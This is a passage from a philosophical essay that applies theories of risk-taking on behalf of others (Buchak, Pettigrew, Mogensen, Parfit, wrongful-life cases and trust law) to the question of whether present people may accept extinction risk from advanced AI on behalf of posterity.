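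Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) compares two medical treatments, one certain to shorten a patient's life by two years and the other with a 10% chance of shortening it by 18. The second shortens it by 1.8 years on average, so a patient who maximises expected years of life would choose it. A risk-averse patient with r(p) = p² would count it as a loss of about 3.4 years and choose the first. Either choice seems reasonable for a patient deciding for himself. Thoma sees three possible views about a surrogate: she may use any reasonable attitude to risk, must use one particular attitude, or must use the patient's own.

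Some philosophers reject Buchak's theory altogether. According to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, *Rational risk-aversion* (2024) objects that someone who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent to choosing between them at random. With r(p) = p², a person is indifferent between a guaranteed 1 and a 50% chance of 4, but values a coin toss between the two at only 0.75. Giving something up to avoid the toss is strange, but so is telling Thoma's patient that he is irrational to worry about losing 18 years.

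### The most cautious reasonable person

Under Buchak's Risk Principle, a surrogate who knows the person's attitude to risk should use that attitude when choosing for them. Otherwise, the surrogate should assume that the person has the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason.

Buchak bases the rule on the complaints a person might make afterwards, and says we consider "what no one could fault us for". If a risk turns out badly, the person may ask why the surrogate took it. A surrogate who followed the rule can answer either that the person would have taken the risk himself or that no reasonable person would have refused it as too dangerous.

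The rule needs a limit, because a sufficiently cautious person would never leave the house. Buchak tentatively suggests that a reasonable person could care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. At that limit, the better half gets one-sixth of the weight, so r(0.5) = 1/6. Buchak thinks most people are far less cautious than this.

If we treat pounds as utility, the grandchild's gamble is worth £100,000 plus one-sixth of the extra £300,000, or £150,000. This is less than the certain £180,000, so the judge should refuse the gamble.

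Buchak rejects the more extreme rule of looking only at the worst outcome, because it gives no weight to the chance of something better. The rule would also be useless for comparing dangers to humanity. If extinction is the worst outcome of two policies, the rule ranks them equally, even if one carries a 1% risk of extinction and the other 50%.

Her main application is to climate policy. In her invented example, one policy leaves industry free and carries a 5% risk of drastic climate change, which would be worth −10,000 to future people. Avoiding it would be worth 500 to them. A precautionary policy cuts the risk to 1% but lowers the value of avoiding the disaster to 0. The free policy has the higher expected utility for them, −25 against −100. With r(p) = p^2.5, which is close to Buchak's limit, the risk-weighted values are about −764 and −248, so the precautionary policy is better.

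She concludes that we should choose very cautiously when a decision's largest effects fall on a large group of future people. Present people may prefer the free policy, but there will be at least as many future people, and they have more to lose. She argues that present people's attitudes to risk could stand in for posterity's if future people had authorised us to decide for them, as voters authorise a politician, or if we had good evidence that they would resemble us. She thinks neither condition is met.

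### Is caution the right default?

Under the Risk Principle, someone who is harmed can complain that the surrogate was too bold, but someone who misses a great benefit cannot complain that the surrogate was too timid. Buchak admitted in 2019 that she did not know why the two cases differ, but she thought the difference matched our ordinary behaviour. If the back seatbelts in her carpool were broken, she would need her passengers' permission to drive them anyway. She would not need their permission to fix the seatbelts first and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to ride without them.

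In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) partly agrees. He imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch. The leader must choose whether to go on or turn back without consulting the others, and if she falls, they will all be badly hurt. She knows that five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that cautious people's attitudes deserve extra weight.

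Pettigrew thinks Buchak gives cautious attitudes too much weight. Under her rule, a surrogate may not take a risk if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the person would reject it as too dangerous. Pettigrew would have the surrogate average the attitudes the person might have, based on the evidence, with some extra weight for the cautious ones. He would also apply the rule only when someone could be harmed. If Budapest is sure to be very good and Bucharest will be either good or wonderful, he sees nothing wrong with booking Bucharest for a cautious friend.

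Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, offer a simpler explanation of the climbing case. The leader should turn back because she should not expose the others to a significant risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why we may give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its average value in cash without asking how they feel about risk. Their explanation seems better for ordinary cases but is less helpful for AI, where every option exposes posterity to serious harm without its consent.

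Thoma reports a review of experiments in which people choosing for others were sometimes more cautious and sometimes bolder than when choosing for themselves. She also describes a proposal that a surrogate may take larger risks for someone who would otherwise have no chance of a minimally decent life, but few people think posterity's prospects without AI are that bleak.

Buchak has since looked for a deeper justification. Thoma describes a 2021 argument in which Buchak treats a patient's possible future selves like different people with competing claims. If we should give priority to people who are worse off, we should also give priority to the patient as he would be if the operation failed. Thoma objects that this reasoning should apply even when we know the patient likes taking risks, yet in that case Buchak would defer to him.

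Buchak (2026) argued in a July conference talk that choosing a risk for one person is closely related to distributing benefits and burdens among several. In her Jack Smart Lecture in Australia later that month, she used this connection to explain why it can be wrong to impose a risk without consent but permissible to deny someone a chance of a benefit, according to ANU's *'Taking Risks for Others', a succesful Jack Smart Lecture* (2026). *Risk attitudes when choosing for others*, which PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in *Analysis*, also defends the principle, arguing that it is wrong to take some risks for people with unknown attitudes even though they could rationally take those risks themselves.

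The connection between risk and distribution is disputed. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Weithman, 2025) criticises the assumption in Buchak's theory of distribution that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. The assumption is more natural for one patient who does not know how his operation will go, because he may or may not recover, whereas nobody could have turned out to be someone else.

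Her recent work also distinguishes caution about risk from caution about uncertain probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* uses the term ambiguity-aversion for a policy of assuming unfavourable probabilities when nobody can state them precisely. The policy matters for AI because experts disagree so much about the probabilities. But it has the same weakness as Jonas's rule about possible catastrophes, because the surrogate would have to assume unfavourable probabilities for wars and pandemics too.

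### When caution changes the answer about AI

If posterity cares only about survival, its attitude to risk makes no difference. Let survival be worth 1 and extinction 0. The value of an option with survival chance p is then r(p), which rises with p, so the option with the better chance always has the higher value. Suppose the chance is 90% without AI and 95% with it. The curve r(p) = p^2.585, which fits Buchak's limit because 0.5^2.585 is about 1/6, gives the two options values of about 0.76 and 0.88, so AI is still better. The limits on AI risk calculated earlier from survival alone therefore apply to timid and bold people alike.

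A third outcome changes this. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction is worth 0, ordinary survival 1, and a flourishing future made possible by AI 3. Suppose also that without AI, humanity has a 90% chance of ordinary survival, while with AI it has a 50% chance of flourishing and a 50% chance of extinction.

- By expected utility, AI wins by 1.5 to 0.9.
- At Buchak's limit, AI is worth 3 × 1/6 = 0.50 and doing without it is worth about 0.76, so AI loses.

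The two surrogates agree on the probabilities and how good each future would be. They disagree only about how much a chance of flourishing can make up for a chance of extinction.

The next table gives the highest AI risk acceptable under each attitude, assuming that humanity has a 90% chance of survival without AI and that safe AI would remove every other danger.

| Attitude to risk | Life after AI is worth 1 | Worth 2 | Worth 3 | Worth 10 |
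|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, r(p) = p | 10% | 55% | 70% | 91% |
| Cautious, r(p) = p² | 10% | 36% | 48% | 72% |
| Buchak's limit, r(p) = p^2.585 | 10% | 31% | 41% | 63% |

Caution lowers the limits a good deal, but they are still higher than most people would call cautious. If flourishing is worth three times as much as ordinary life, a surrogate who follows Buchak may still accept a 41% risk of extinction. Shiffrin's distinction between averting harm and conferring benefits makes a bigger difference, because it excludes pure benefits from the calculation. If everything that makes life after AI better is a pure benefit, the limit returns to 10% in every column.

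The curve is also partly guesswork, because Buchak suggests a weight for a 50% chance and other curves pass through the same point. A different curve could change the limits in every column but the first.

### If survival is also a gamble

Pettigrew uses a similar argument to conclude that if we must be cautious on behalf of future people, we may have to hasten human extinction rather than prevent it. He reasons that humanity's survival is a gamble, because the future might contain enormous suffering.

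His argument is aimed at longtermists, who think the most urgent priorities are ensuring that humanity has a long future and making it a good one. He grants them the assumption that the best future is the one with the most happiness minus suffering. His model has four possible futures.

| Future | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten billion people live wonderful lives for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
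| Shorter or more mediocre future | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Ten billion people live in misery for a billion years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to the Happy Future Fund, which makes extinction slightly less likely, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity. Preventing extinction makes both a wonderful future and a miserable one more likely, but the wonderful one is a hundred times more probable, so giving to the Happy Future Fund has much higher expected utility.

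With r(p) = p^1.5, the wonderful future gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million and the miserable one about 15 in 100 million. The misery now counts about five times as much, so the donor should prefer the Quiet End Foundation. This attitude is much less cautious than Buchak's limit. A birdwatcher with this attitude would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species about as much as seeing 35 for certain, compared with 17 at Buchak's limit.

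The argument is a problem for anyone who opposes AI on the grounds that surrogates should be cautious. Suppose survival without AI means a 98% chance of an ordinary future, worth 1, and a 2% chance of a miserable one, worth −20. Its expected utility is 0.58, so survival is better than extinction, which is worth 0. At Buchak's limit, survival is worth about −0.07, so the cautious surrogate should prefer extinction and count an AI that killed everyone as an improvement. Opponents of AI cannot use the Risk Principle to reject a gamble on flourishing and then ignore its implication that they should reject survival too.

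The danger of lasting misery may come mainly from AI, for example because a small group could use it to rule forever. If so, caution would count heavily against AI. But a dictatorship could also arise without AI, and safe AI might help to prevent one. The surrogate would have to compare the risks of lasting misery and extinction with and without AI.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that hastening extinction is a poor way to prevent misery. A donor could instead oppose totalitarianism directly, which would make a good future more likely and also help people alive today. They also doubt that extinction could come quietly, since most people want children. More realistic methods, such as rushing dangerous AI or building worse weapons, might fail to kill everyone and leave the survivors miserable. These practical objections are a good reply to the Quiet End Foundation, but if a painless extinction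 were available, a surrogate at Buchak's limit might still have to choose it.

They find another odd result, about delay. Suppose two planets each face a 30% chance of dystopia, worth −100, and a 70% chance of utopia, worth 100, with the same outcome on both. With r(p) = p², this gamble is worse than extinction, so we would end civilisation here sooner or later. If we wait, we have a 50% chance of also being able to stop the gamble on the other planet. Yet waiting has a value of −15.5, compared with −2 for acting now. Under this cautious formula, the lower chance of the best result reduces the value more than the lower chance of the worst result raises it. A surrogate who wants to delay AI to keep more options open should therefore check that his attitude to risk supports waiting.

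Pettigrew says he does not know what to conclude, and does not expect readers to change where they donate. One could reject his assumption that only happiness and suffering matter. In his model, if art, science and other achievements made the wonderful future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, someone with r(p) = p^1.5 would again prefer the Happy Future Fund. With r(p) = p^1.6, even making that future eight times as valuable would not be enough.

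### One gamble for humanity or many for individuals

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects to both Buchak's conclusion about future people and Pettigrew's use of it. He asks how a surrogate should combine risks to many people. The surrogate could add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then apply r to the totals, or apply r to each person's own prospects and then add up the results. The two methods give the same answer under ordinary expected utility with a fixed group of people, but their answers can differ under risk-weighted utility.

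His example has two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, and a lottery with 100 tickets. The surrogate chooses a plan before anyone draws a ticket.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan E | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5m, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1m |
| Plan F | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $5m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 |

Suppose both have the attitude r(p) = p², and $5 million is worth twice as much to each as $1 million. Afryea values plan F at 1 and plan E at about 0.99, because F guarantees her $1 million. Beom-seok values F at 0.02 and E at about 0.012, because he will probably get nothing either way and would rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million. So both prefer F. But whichever ticket comes up, the two plans produce the same pair of prizes and differ at most in who gets which. A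 surrogate who looks at the totals will be indifferent between them.

Mogensen thinks the surrogate should choose F. Buchak based the Risk Principle on the idea that we should be able to justify a risk to each person who bears it, and it is hard to justify E to two people who would both rather have F. But F does not lead to a better total under any ticket, so anyone who cares only about the best outcomes has no reason to prefer it. The Risk Principle therefore suits people who think we owe each individual a justification, while the longtermists Pettigrew is arguing with usually care about the total.

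Pettigrew replied in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), after seeing an earlier draft. He thinks we have to justify our choice of r to the people affected, but not the final decision. In his example, Asa and Bea can each have 2 for certain, or one of them can have 5 and the other nothing, depending on the stock market. Both are cautious and prefer the certain 2. But the gamble always gives a total of 5 instead of 4, so someone who wants the largest total should choose it. That person can tell Asa and Bea that they used the pair's attitude to risk, but applied it to the total rather than to each share.

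Bea might reasonably find this unconvincing. The total is certain under both options, so her attitude to risk has no effect on the decision. Mogensen makes the same point about plan E, which a surrogate could defend equally well under any attitude to risk. Respecting people's attitudes should sometimes help them get the option they all prefer.

However, starting with each person's own prospects does not work for people who may never exist. To calculate what a gamble is worth to Afryea, the surrogate needs to know how well off she is in every outcome. If she does not exist in one of them, she has no level of welfare there, so her expected welfare is undefined, with or without risk weighting, and so is the sum of everyone's expected welfare. The surrogate can still add up people's welfare within each outcome, but using those totals brings back the original problem.

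Mogensen considers three ways out:

- The surrogate could count only people who are certain to exist. Mogensen finds this reasonable, but it would make the Risk Principle almost irrelevant to the distant future.
- The surrogate could say that people who never exist have a welfare of zero. Some philosophers accept this. Mogensen finds it incredible, and compares it to giving logic a temperature.
- The surrogate could work out each person's prospects on the assumption that they exist, and then apply r again to the different possible populations.

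The last approach resembles what English judges do when they imagine that an unborn grandchild has been born. Mogensen rejects it with an example from Timothy Luke Williamson, in which adding a person, Csaba, whose life is worth living makes an option look worse. The option has three equally likely outcomes. Before Csaba is added, each outcome contains a different group of people, so the method compares the groups' totals, which are 4, 10 and 10. With r(p) = p², the option is worth about 6.7. Adding Csaba to the third outcome, with a welfare of 1, gives it the same people as the second. The method now treats two of those people as each facing a gamble between 10 and 0, and the option's value falls to about 4.6, which it should not do, since nobody is worse off.

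A judge in a trust case rarely faces this difficulty, because he considers each possible baby separately. But a surrogate for posterity who wants to weigh gains against losses has to combine an enormous number of possible populations.

One problem with substituted judgment was that the decision about AI helps to form the values that posterity will use to judge it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find the same problem with attitudes to risk. They imagine a couple who can have a child now, in a turbulent period, or a different child later, when life is calm. The first would have an uncertain future and grow up timid, and the second would have a safe one and grow up bold. Each child's attitude would favour the choice the parents did not make. Buchak's default avoids this problem because it is the same whoever is born, but it also takes no account of what that person would prefer.

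The earlier comparison between AI and ordinary survival applied r to humanity as if it were a single patient. Buchak's reason for caution does not clearly support treating humanity this way, because it concerns complaints by individuals. A woman who would have been born in 2300 cannot complain that we took too much risk with her if she never exists as a result.

The principle does apply to people who will exist either way, such as the girl born just before the launch of advanced AI. Ordinary expected utility allowed an AI risk of up to about 6.4% for her, if safe AI would remove every other danger. Buchak's limit lowers this only to about 6.3%. She could die young whether or not AI is launched, so extra caution makes AI and the background dangers look worse by almost the same amount.

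## When the decision settles who will exist

A surgeon who operates on an unconscious driver after a crash is deciding for someone who already exists. A decision about advanced AI affects which people are born, and if it goes badly enough, nobody is born. This difference strains the comparison between posterity and a patient more than any other, because it makes it hard to say who the patient is.

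### A child who would have been someone else

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a baby. Because she is so young, she gives him a bad start in life, though his life is still worth living. If she waited a few years, she would conceive from a different egg and sperm and have a different child. The boy she has now would never exist, so her decision is not worse for him, even though it is natural to tell her that waiting would be better for her child. Most people still think she should wait, but it is hard to say why. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

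Public decisions have the same effect on a larger scale. Parfit asks how many of us would have been born if nobody had invented railways or cars. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, he gives the example of the 1974 British miners' strike, which made television close down an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. In *Climate Change, War, and the Non-Identity Problem* (2021), the philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that a century after a large shift in energy and social policy, the vast majority of people would be different from those who would otherwise have lived.

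The launch of a superintelligence would probably quickly change who is conceived, since people everywhere would hear about it within hours. The roughly 100 million babies already in the womb would be the same people with or without the launch, but hardly anyone conceived much later would be.

Suppose that without AI, a pandemic would kill a woman called Nadia in 2070. If people develop AI and it prevents the pandemic, it does not save Nadia, because her parents never have her. A man called Tom lives in her town instead. Tom was never in danger from the pandemic, since he would not have existed in the world where it happened. So if the AI later malfunctions and kills him, its developers cannot tell his family that he would otherwise have died of the disease, whereas the surgeon could say something like that to the driver's family. But refusing AI would not have protected Tom either, because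 he would never have lived.

### Parfit's unconscious patient

Parfit compared future people with an unconscious patient when discussing nuclear waste. In his example, a community chooses a risky energy policy because it will make people somewhat richer for two centuries. Radiation then leaks, killing and injuring thousands of people, none of whom would have existed under the safe policy.

A surgeon saves an unconscious woman from blindness but leaves a scar on her face. Parfit thinks the surgeon deserves no blame, because he could not consult her and knew the operation would not be worse for her. The community could apparently offer the same defence. It could not consult people who would live two centuries later, and its policy was not worse for them, since they would not have existed under any other.

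Parfit finds two gaps in this defence. The surgeon's patient gained her sight, which made up for the scar, but the community's victims gained only their existence, and whether that counts as a benefit is debatable. The community also had a better alternative, since under the safe policy it would have had different descendants, unharmed by radiation.

He shows why the alternative matters by imagining another 14-year-old, who knows that an illness will make her sterile within a year. If she has a baby now, he will have the same bad start as the other girl's son. But she cannot have a luckier child later, and her choice seems beyond criticism. So the objection to the other girl's choice must be that she could have had a child with a better start, not what the choice does to her son.

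Parfit suggested explaining this with the principle that, if the same number of people would live either way, it is bad if those who live are worse off than those who would otherwise have lived. He also thought it made no moral difference whether the same people would exist in both cases. To test this, he compared two medical programmes. One would treat pregnant women to prevent a disability in 1,000 children a year. The other would advise women to delay conception by two months, so that 1,000 healthy children were born each year instead of 1,000 different children with the disability. He judged the programmes equally worthwhile.

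Others disagree. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, reports that many people accept a two-tier view, on which we have some reason to avoid such effects, but less reason than if they were worse for somebody.

If Parfit is right, a surrogate can still compare Nadia's prospects with Tom's almost as if they were one person. On the two-tier view, the dangers of AI and pandemics both count for less, so the comparison between them stays roughly the same. But posterity's interests also count for less against those of the living. Posterity's surrogate would usually launch AI later than self-interested living people would, so someone who gave posterity less weight would choose an earlier date.

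### A guardian for whoever is born

One answer is that the surrogate protects whoever turns out to exist. A council might build a nursery school that will open in six years. None of its pupils has been conceived yet, but the council still has to install a safe boiler. If the boiler explodes, the council could hardly defend itself by showing that noise from the building site had changed when the neighbours conceived, and so which children they had.

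The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intergenerational justice supports this answer. Future people have no rights now, but they will have them when they live, and our actions today can violate those rights. The entry measures harm against a threshold, such as having enough to live on, rather than against how the same person would otherwise have fared. On this view, Tom can complain if AI leaves him without enough food, even though he would not have existed without AI.

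Martin Gunderson's *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (2008) makes a related proposal about genetic changes that children would inherit. Whatever later people want, we can try to make sure they can think about right and wrong and act on their conclusions.

A guardian for whoever is born has an unusual job, because his decision can change who is born. Parfit jokes about a general who always makes his side the winning side, either by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. A surrogate who says that AI is better for posterity may be more like the general who changes sides, since he has replaced one group of people with a luckier one. Parfit thought this could be just as good as helping the original group. But a hospital that cut its death rate by admitting healthier patients would not normally say it had cured anybody, and the surrogate may likewise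 not have helped anybody.

The guardian model also gives no guidance on extinction. If AI killed everyone on the day of its launch, the guardian would have no future child to represent. The council must make the nursery safe for any children who attend, but this duty doesn't require anyone to have children. According to the encyclopedia entry, nobody has a right to be brought into existence, and preventing someone's existence does not harm them.

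### Can creating someone wrong them?

Seana Shiffrin's rule about harming people for pure benefits leads to a different answer. Parents expose a child to illness, grief and eventually death without the child's consent. They cannot justify this as saving the child from something worse, because a child who is never conceived suffers nothing. Life may be a wonderful gift, but like Wealthy's gold it is a pure benefit, which by itself does not justify imposing serious harm without consent. Shiffrin thinks having children is morally riskier than people assume, though she does not conclude that nobody should do it. She also thinks parents may owe their children something for the serious burdens they impose, even if the children are glad to be alive.

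This gives Tom a complaint against the people who created both him and the AI that might kill him. But Nadia has a similar complaint against the people who created her in a world full of dangerous viruses. The only way to be sure of never wronging future people in this way is to have no children. A surrogate would still have to work out which group would suffer more harm.

Judges have considered such complaints in "wrongful life" cases, in which a child, usually disabled, sues over having been born. Mary McKay was born partly deaf and blind because her mother had caught German measles early in pregnancy. The doctors had missed the infection, and her mother said she would have had an abortion if she had known. In 1982 the English Court of Appeal rejected Mary's claim. The judges did not want to hold that a disabled child's life was not worth preserving. They also saw no way to set damages,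 which would have meant comparing her life with not existing.

Most American courts have given similar reasons. In the same year, California's Supreme Court reached a compromise in the case of Joy Turpin, who was born deaf. Her parents had conceived her after specialists failed to discover that her older sister had hereditary deafness. The court denied Joy damages for having been born but let her claim the extra cost of teaching and hearing equipment.

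Steinbock and McClamrock (1994) conclude in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* that a child can rarely meet Joel Feinberg's strict conditions for having been harmed by being brought into existence. They suggest that having children in terrible circumstances can still be wrong because of what responsible parents owe their children.

Evie Toombes, a 20-year-old show jumper with spina bifida, did better in an English court in 2021. She said her mother's doctor had failed to advise her mother to wait and take folic acid before conceiving. The doctor disputed this, but the judge accepted it and found that with the right advice, her mother would have waited and had "a normal healthy child". In *Compensation for Wrongful Life?*, McMahan points out that this child would have been a different person. He thinks the doctor acted wrongly, because there is a moral reason to bring a better-off person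 into existence instead of a different, worse-off one. But he finds it puzzling that Toombes should be the one to receive damages, since she has a good life and would not exist without the mistake.

The puzzle about damages matters less to a surrogate, who decides before anyone is born and is not paying compensation. If McMahan is right, the doctor should have given better advice even though Toombes cannot wish, for her own sake, that he had. Likewise, it could be wrong to launch AI at a 10% risk when waiting would cut the risk to 2%, even though everyone born after a successful early launch would never have existed if the launch had been delayed.

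### Extinction without victims among posterity

Parfit also imagined that people discover how to live for a thousand years, but only by a method that leaves them unable to have children. Everybody chooses this, and after they die, human history ends. Nobody is worse off, since everyone got what they wanted and there are no future people to miss out. Parfit still thought this would probably be very much worse than if humanity had continued, given what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years.

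Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2020), considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to people who already exist, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that contractualism, the kind of theory Scanlon defends, can admit only the last two. This fits Scanlon's idea that a trustee has to speak for somebody.

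If she is right, a surrogate who counts only wrongs to posterity reaches a very strange conclusion. Suppose launching AI carries a 50% chance of killing everyone on the first day, and would otherwise remove all danger. Without AI, there is a 10% chance that a war kills all ten billion people alive in 2150. Launching has no expected victims among posterity, because posterity would not yet exist on the first day, while refusing has a billion. The surrogate should therefore recommend launching, even if the risk were 99%.

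Counting the eight billion people alive today would reverse the answer in this example, since a 50% risk of killing them all means four billion expected deaths. But the objection to the launch would then be based entirely on the risk to the living, most of whom are adults who could agree to it for themselves. If they all did, posterity's surrogate would have no grounds to object.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object to the assumption that merely possible people cannot be harmed. If people who never exist can be victims, the surrogate has someone to protect from extinction. But the surrogate would then seem to have far too many people to represent, because almost any policy prevents the existence of all the people who would have lived under another one. Gregory Crespi, a law professor, argues that even the most modest right to exist would forbid both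 adopting a policy and not adopting it.

The other possibility is that keeping humanity going matters for impersonal reasons, which do not depend on any particular person's interests. Utilitarians usually appeal to the happiness that future people would enjoy. In an abstract from Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton reports the common objection that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create happy people. He adds that a dystopia could contain more net happiness than a utopia, so the utilitarian view does not explain why losing a utopian future would be terrible but losing a dystopian one would not.

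One could appeal instead to the value of science, art or reasoning itself, or to Jonas's duty to ensure that human beings exist. These reasons seem strong to many people, including some who doubt that more happy lives are better in themselves. But someone who acts on them is more like the caretaker of an old cathedral than a surrogate. The caretaker may have to choose between risky repairs and slow decay, and needs to estimate the chance of a collapse, but the cathedral has no wishes or attitude toward risk to consider.

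### Will they thank us later?

Supporters of AI might reply that future people will be grateful if it goes well. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972), which discusses when it is right to restrict people for their own good, describes a parent's restrictions on a child as a kind of "wager" that the child will later see they were wise. A girl who hates going to the dentist at six may be glad at thirty that her father made her go. According to Eric Chwang, Dworkin was the first to suggest that later agreement could justify an intervention, though he limited the idea unnecessarily to parents. Rosemary Carter developed the idea in more detail in 1977.

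Gunderson denies that later approval is consent. He borrows an example from Tziporah Kasachkoff, in which someone steals her property and she later approves. Her approval cannot turn the theft into a loan. A right to refuse treatment would also give patients little protection if surgeons could operate first and find out afterwards whether the patient objected.

This seems right, but the father in Dworkin's example might not need consent. He could treat his daughter's later approval as evidence that he chose well, since she now knows what dentists are for and what bad teeth would have been like. Whether later approval could be evidence that accepting AI risk was the right choice depends on who would exist to give it.

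Parfit suggested that when we cannot ask for someone's consent, we should ask whether they would later regret what we are doing. In a later version of his nuclear example, the radiation gives people an incurable disease that kills them at about 40. They would be sorry to die young, but as long as their lives were worth living, they would not regret the policy, because without it they would never have been born. The policy therefore passes the test, even though it kills them.

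Parfit also mentions a real letter to *The Times*. After a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a middle-aged man whose mother had been 14 when he was born wrote in to object. His early years had been hard, but his life was now well worth living, and he found it outrageous to suggest that it would have been better if he had never been born. Parfit still thought the politician was right. He added that if he were such a child, he could agree that his mother should have waited without being sorry that she had him.

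Crespi takes this much further. He imagines putting highly radioactive waste into steel barrels that last about 200 years, dropping them into the Pacific and forgetting about them. Almost everyone born centuries later would owe their existence to the dumping and would presumably approve of it. He calls any such policy "self-validating", and concludes that ordinary secular ethics based on consequences gives us no obligations to distant generations. It seems more sensible to conclude that later approval is a bad test for choosing a policy, since every policy passes it.

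The risk of extinction adds a second bias. Suppose a hundred planets each launch an AI, and people whose lives go badly afterwards say they wish their ancestors had refused.

| Gamble on each planet | Planets where it goes well | Planets with survivors living badly | Planets with nobody left | Inhabited planets that approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of extinction | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
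| 80% chance of extinction | 20 | 0 | 80 | 100% |
| 20% chance of a bad life for survivors | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |

In the first two rows, everyone who can judge the gamble has benefited from it. A surrogate could therefore predict unanimous approval before taking either gamble, so he cannot use that prediction to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Approval is lower in the third row only because someone survives to object, which means a developer could guarantee unanimous approval by making sure that any accident killed everyone.

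This problem is smaller in surgery. If an operation kills 20 patients out of 100, the 80 who recover may all be grateful, but the hospital has records of the 20 who died, and their families can ask questions. Dworkin's father could also have made a mistake that his daughter could tell him about.

Posterity's considered judgment might count for more than its gratitude. Historians on one of the 20 lucky planets could study the old safety tests, work out that the risk had been 80%, and conclude that their ancestors had been appallingly reckless. They could believe this and still be glad to be alive, as Parfit could have been glad that his mother did not wait. But to predict their verdict, a surrogate has to assess the evidence about the risk himself, since they would judge him on it. The AI may also have partly shaped their values, as the discussion of substituted judgment showed.

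### Catastrophes with survivors

An AI catastrophe might not kill everyone. It could destroy most of the world's power grids and leave a few hundred million people to start again, or it could help a small group rule everyone else for centuries. In these cases there would be people with grounds for complaint, so posterity would be more like a patient for whom a surrogate decides.

If the AI launch went badly, people who already existed at the time, including babies in the womb, would have the clearest complaints. They would be worse off than if nobody had launched the AI, just as a patient is worse off after a botched operation. The youngest would have needed a surrogate, and the usual rules for surrogates would fit them well because they would have existed whatever the surrogate decided.

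People born later might have lives not worth living. McMahan thinks that causing someone to have such a life is bad for that person, even though it is not worse for them than some other life they could have had, and that there is a strong moral reason not to do it. Telling these people that they owe their existence to the launch would not answer their complaint, because that is part of what they are complaining about.

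Most descendants of survivors would probably fall somewhere in between. A woman born forty years after the collapse might drink from a dirty river and have lost two children to infections that antibiotics used to cure. She may be glad to be alive, like the man who wrote to *The Times*, and she knows she would not have existed without the collapse. But she may also think that people owed her clean water, as the council owed its pupils a safe boiler. Parfit accepted that he could not assume everyone in such a position would waive their rights, and that these rights may provide some objection to what we did.

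The decision about AI would then be more like the one in Jonathan Simms's case, where the judge wanted to know that a failed treatment would not leave him alive and suffering. A surrogate for this woman could also ask for things that would be useless against extinction, such as seed stores, water filters and printed instructions for making antibiotics. These would help the people who had to live with the result, but they would not show that the risk was worth taking, just as Joy Turpin's hearing equipment did not make the specialists' mistake acceptable.

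## Who may act as surrogate, and conflicts of interest

A woman born after an AI catastrophe might also ask who had the right to take the risk. Hospitals can usually say who had the right to accept a risk for a patient, because a surrogate's authority must have a source.

Adults can choose their own surrogate while they have capacity, usually by signing a power of attorney. If a patient never chose anyone, most American states list the relatives who can decide, generally starting with the husband or wife. In England, an adult patient's next of kin have only a right to be consulted, though many families believe they have the power to decide. A court can also appoint someone, as New Jersey's highest court did when it made Karen Quinlan's father her guardian.

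Surrogates can also lose their authority. In England, divorce normally ends a power of attorney given to a spouse, and a judge can remove a surrogate who acts against the patient's interests. Parents usually keep their general authority over a child, but a judge can take a single decision away from them, as happened in the Charlie Gard case.

Future people have not signed a power of attorney, and no court has appointed present people to act for them. Present people's best claim to be their surrogates is kinship, since they are the ancestors of future people. But the law lets relatives decide for a patient because they usually know and love the patient, and nobody alive today knows the people who will be born in 2300.

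### The rule against conflicts

Trustees face a stricter rule than relatives. In the English case *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of Romford Market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The Lord Chancellor, Lord King, made him hand over the lease and the profits. King admitted that it might seem hard for the trustee to be the only person who could not have the lease. But he thought that if trustees could keep such leases, few would try very hard to renew them for children.

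The trustee lost even though the child could not have had the lease anyway, and nobody had to prove the trustee was dishonest. In *Bray v Ford* (1896), Lord Herschell explained that, human nature being what it is, someone in this position may put self-interest before duty. A judge reviewing the decision years later usually cannot tell whether that happened, so it is simpler to forbid the conflict.

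A trustee may profit if the beneficiaries agree with full knowledge of the facts, if the person who set up the trust allowed it, or if a court approves. None of these exceptions is available to present people, because posterity cannot agree, nobody set up the trust, and there is no court to ask.

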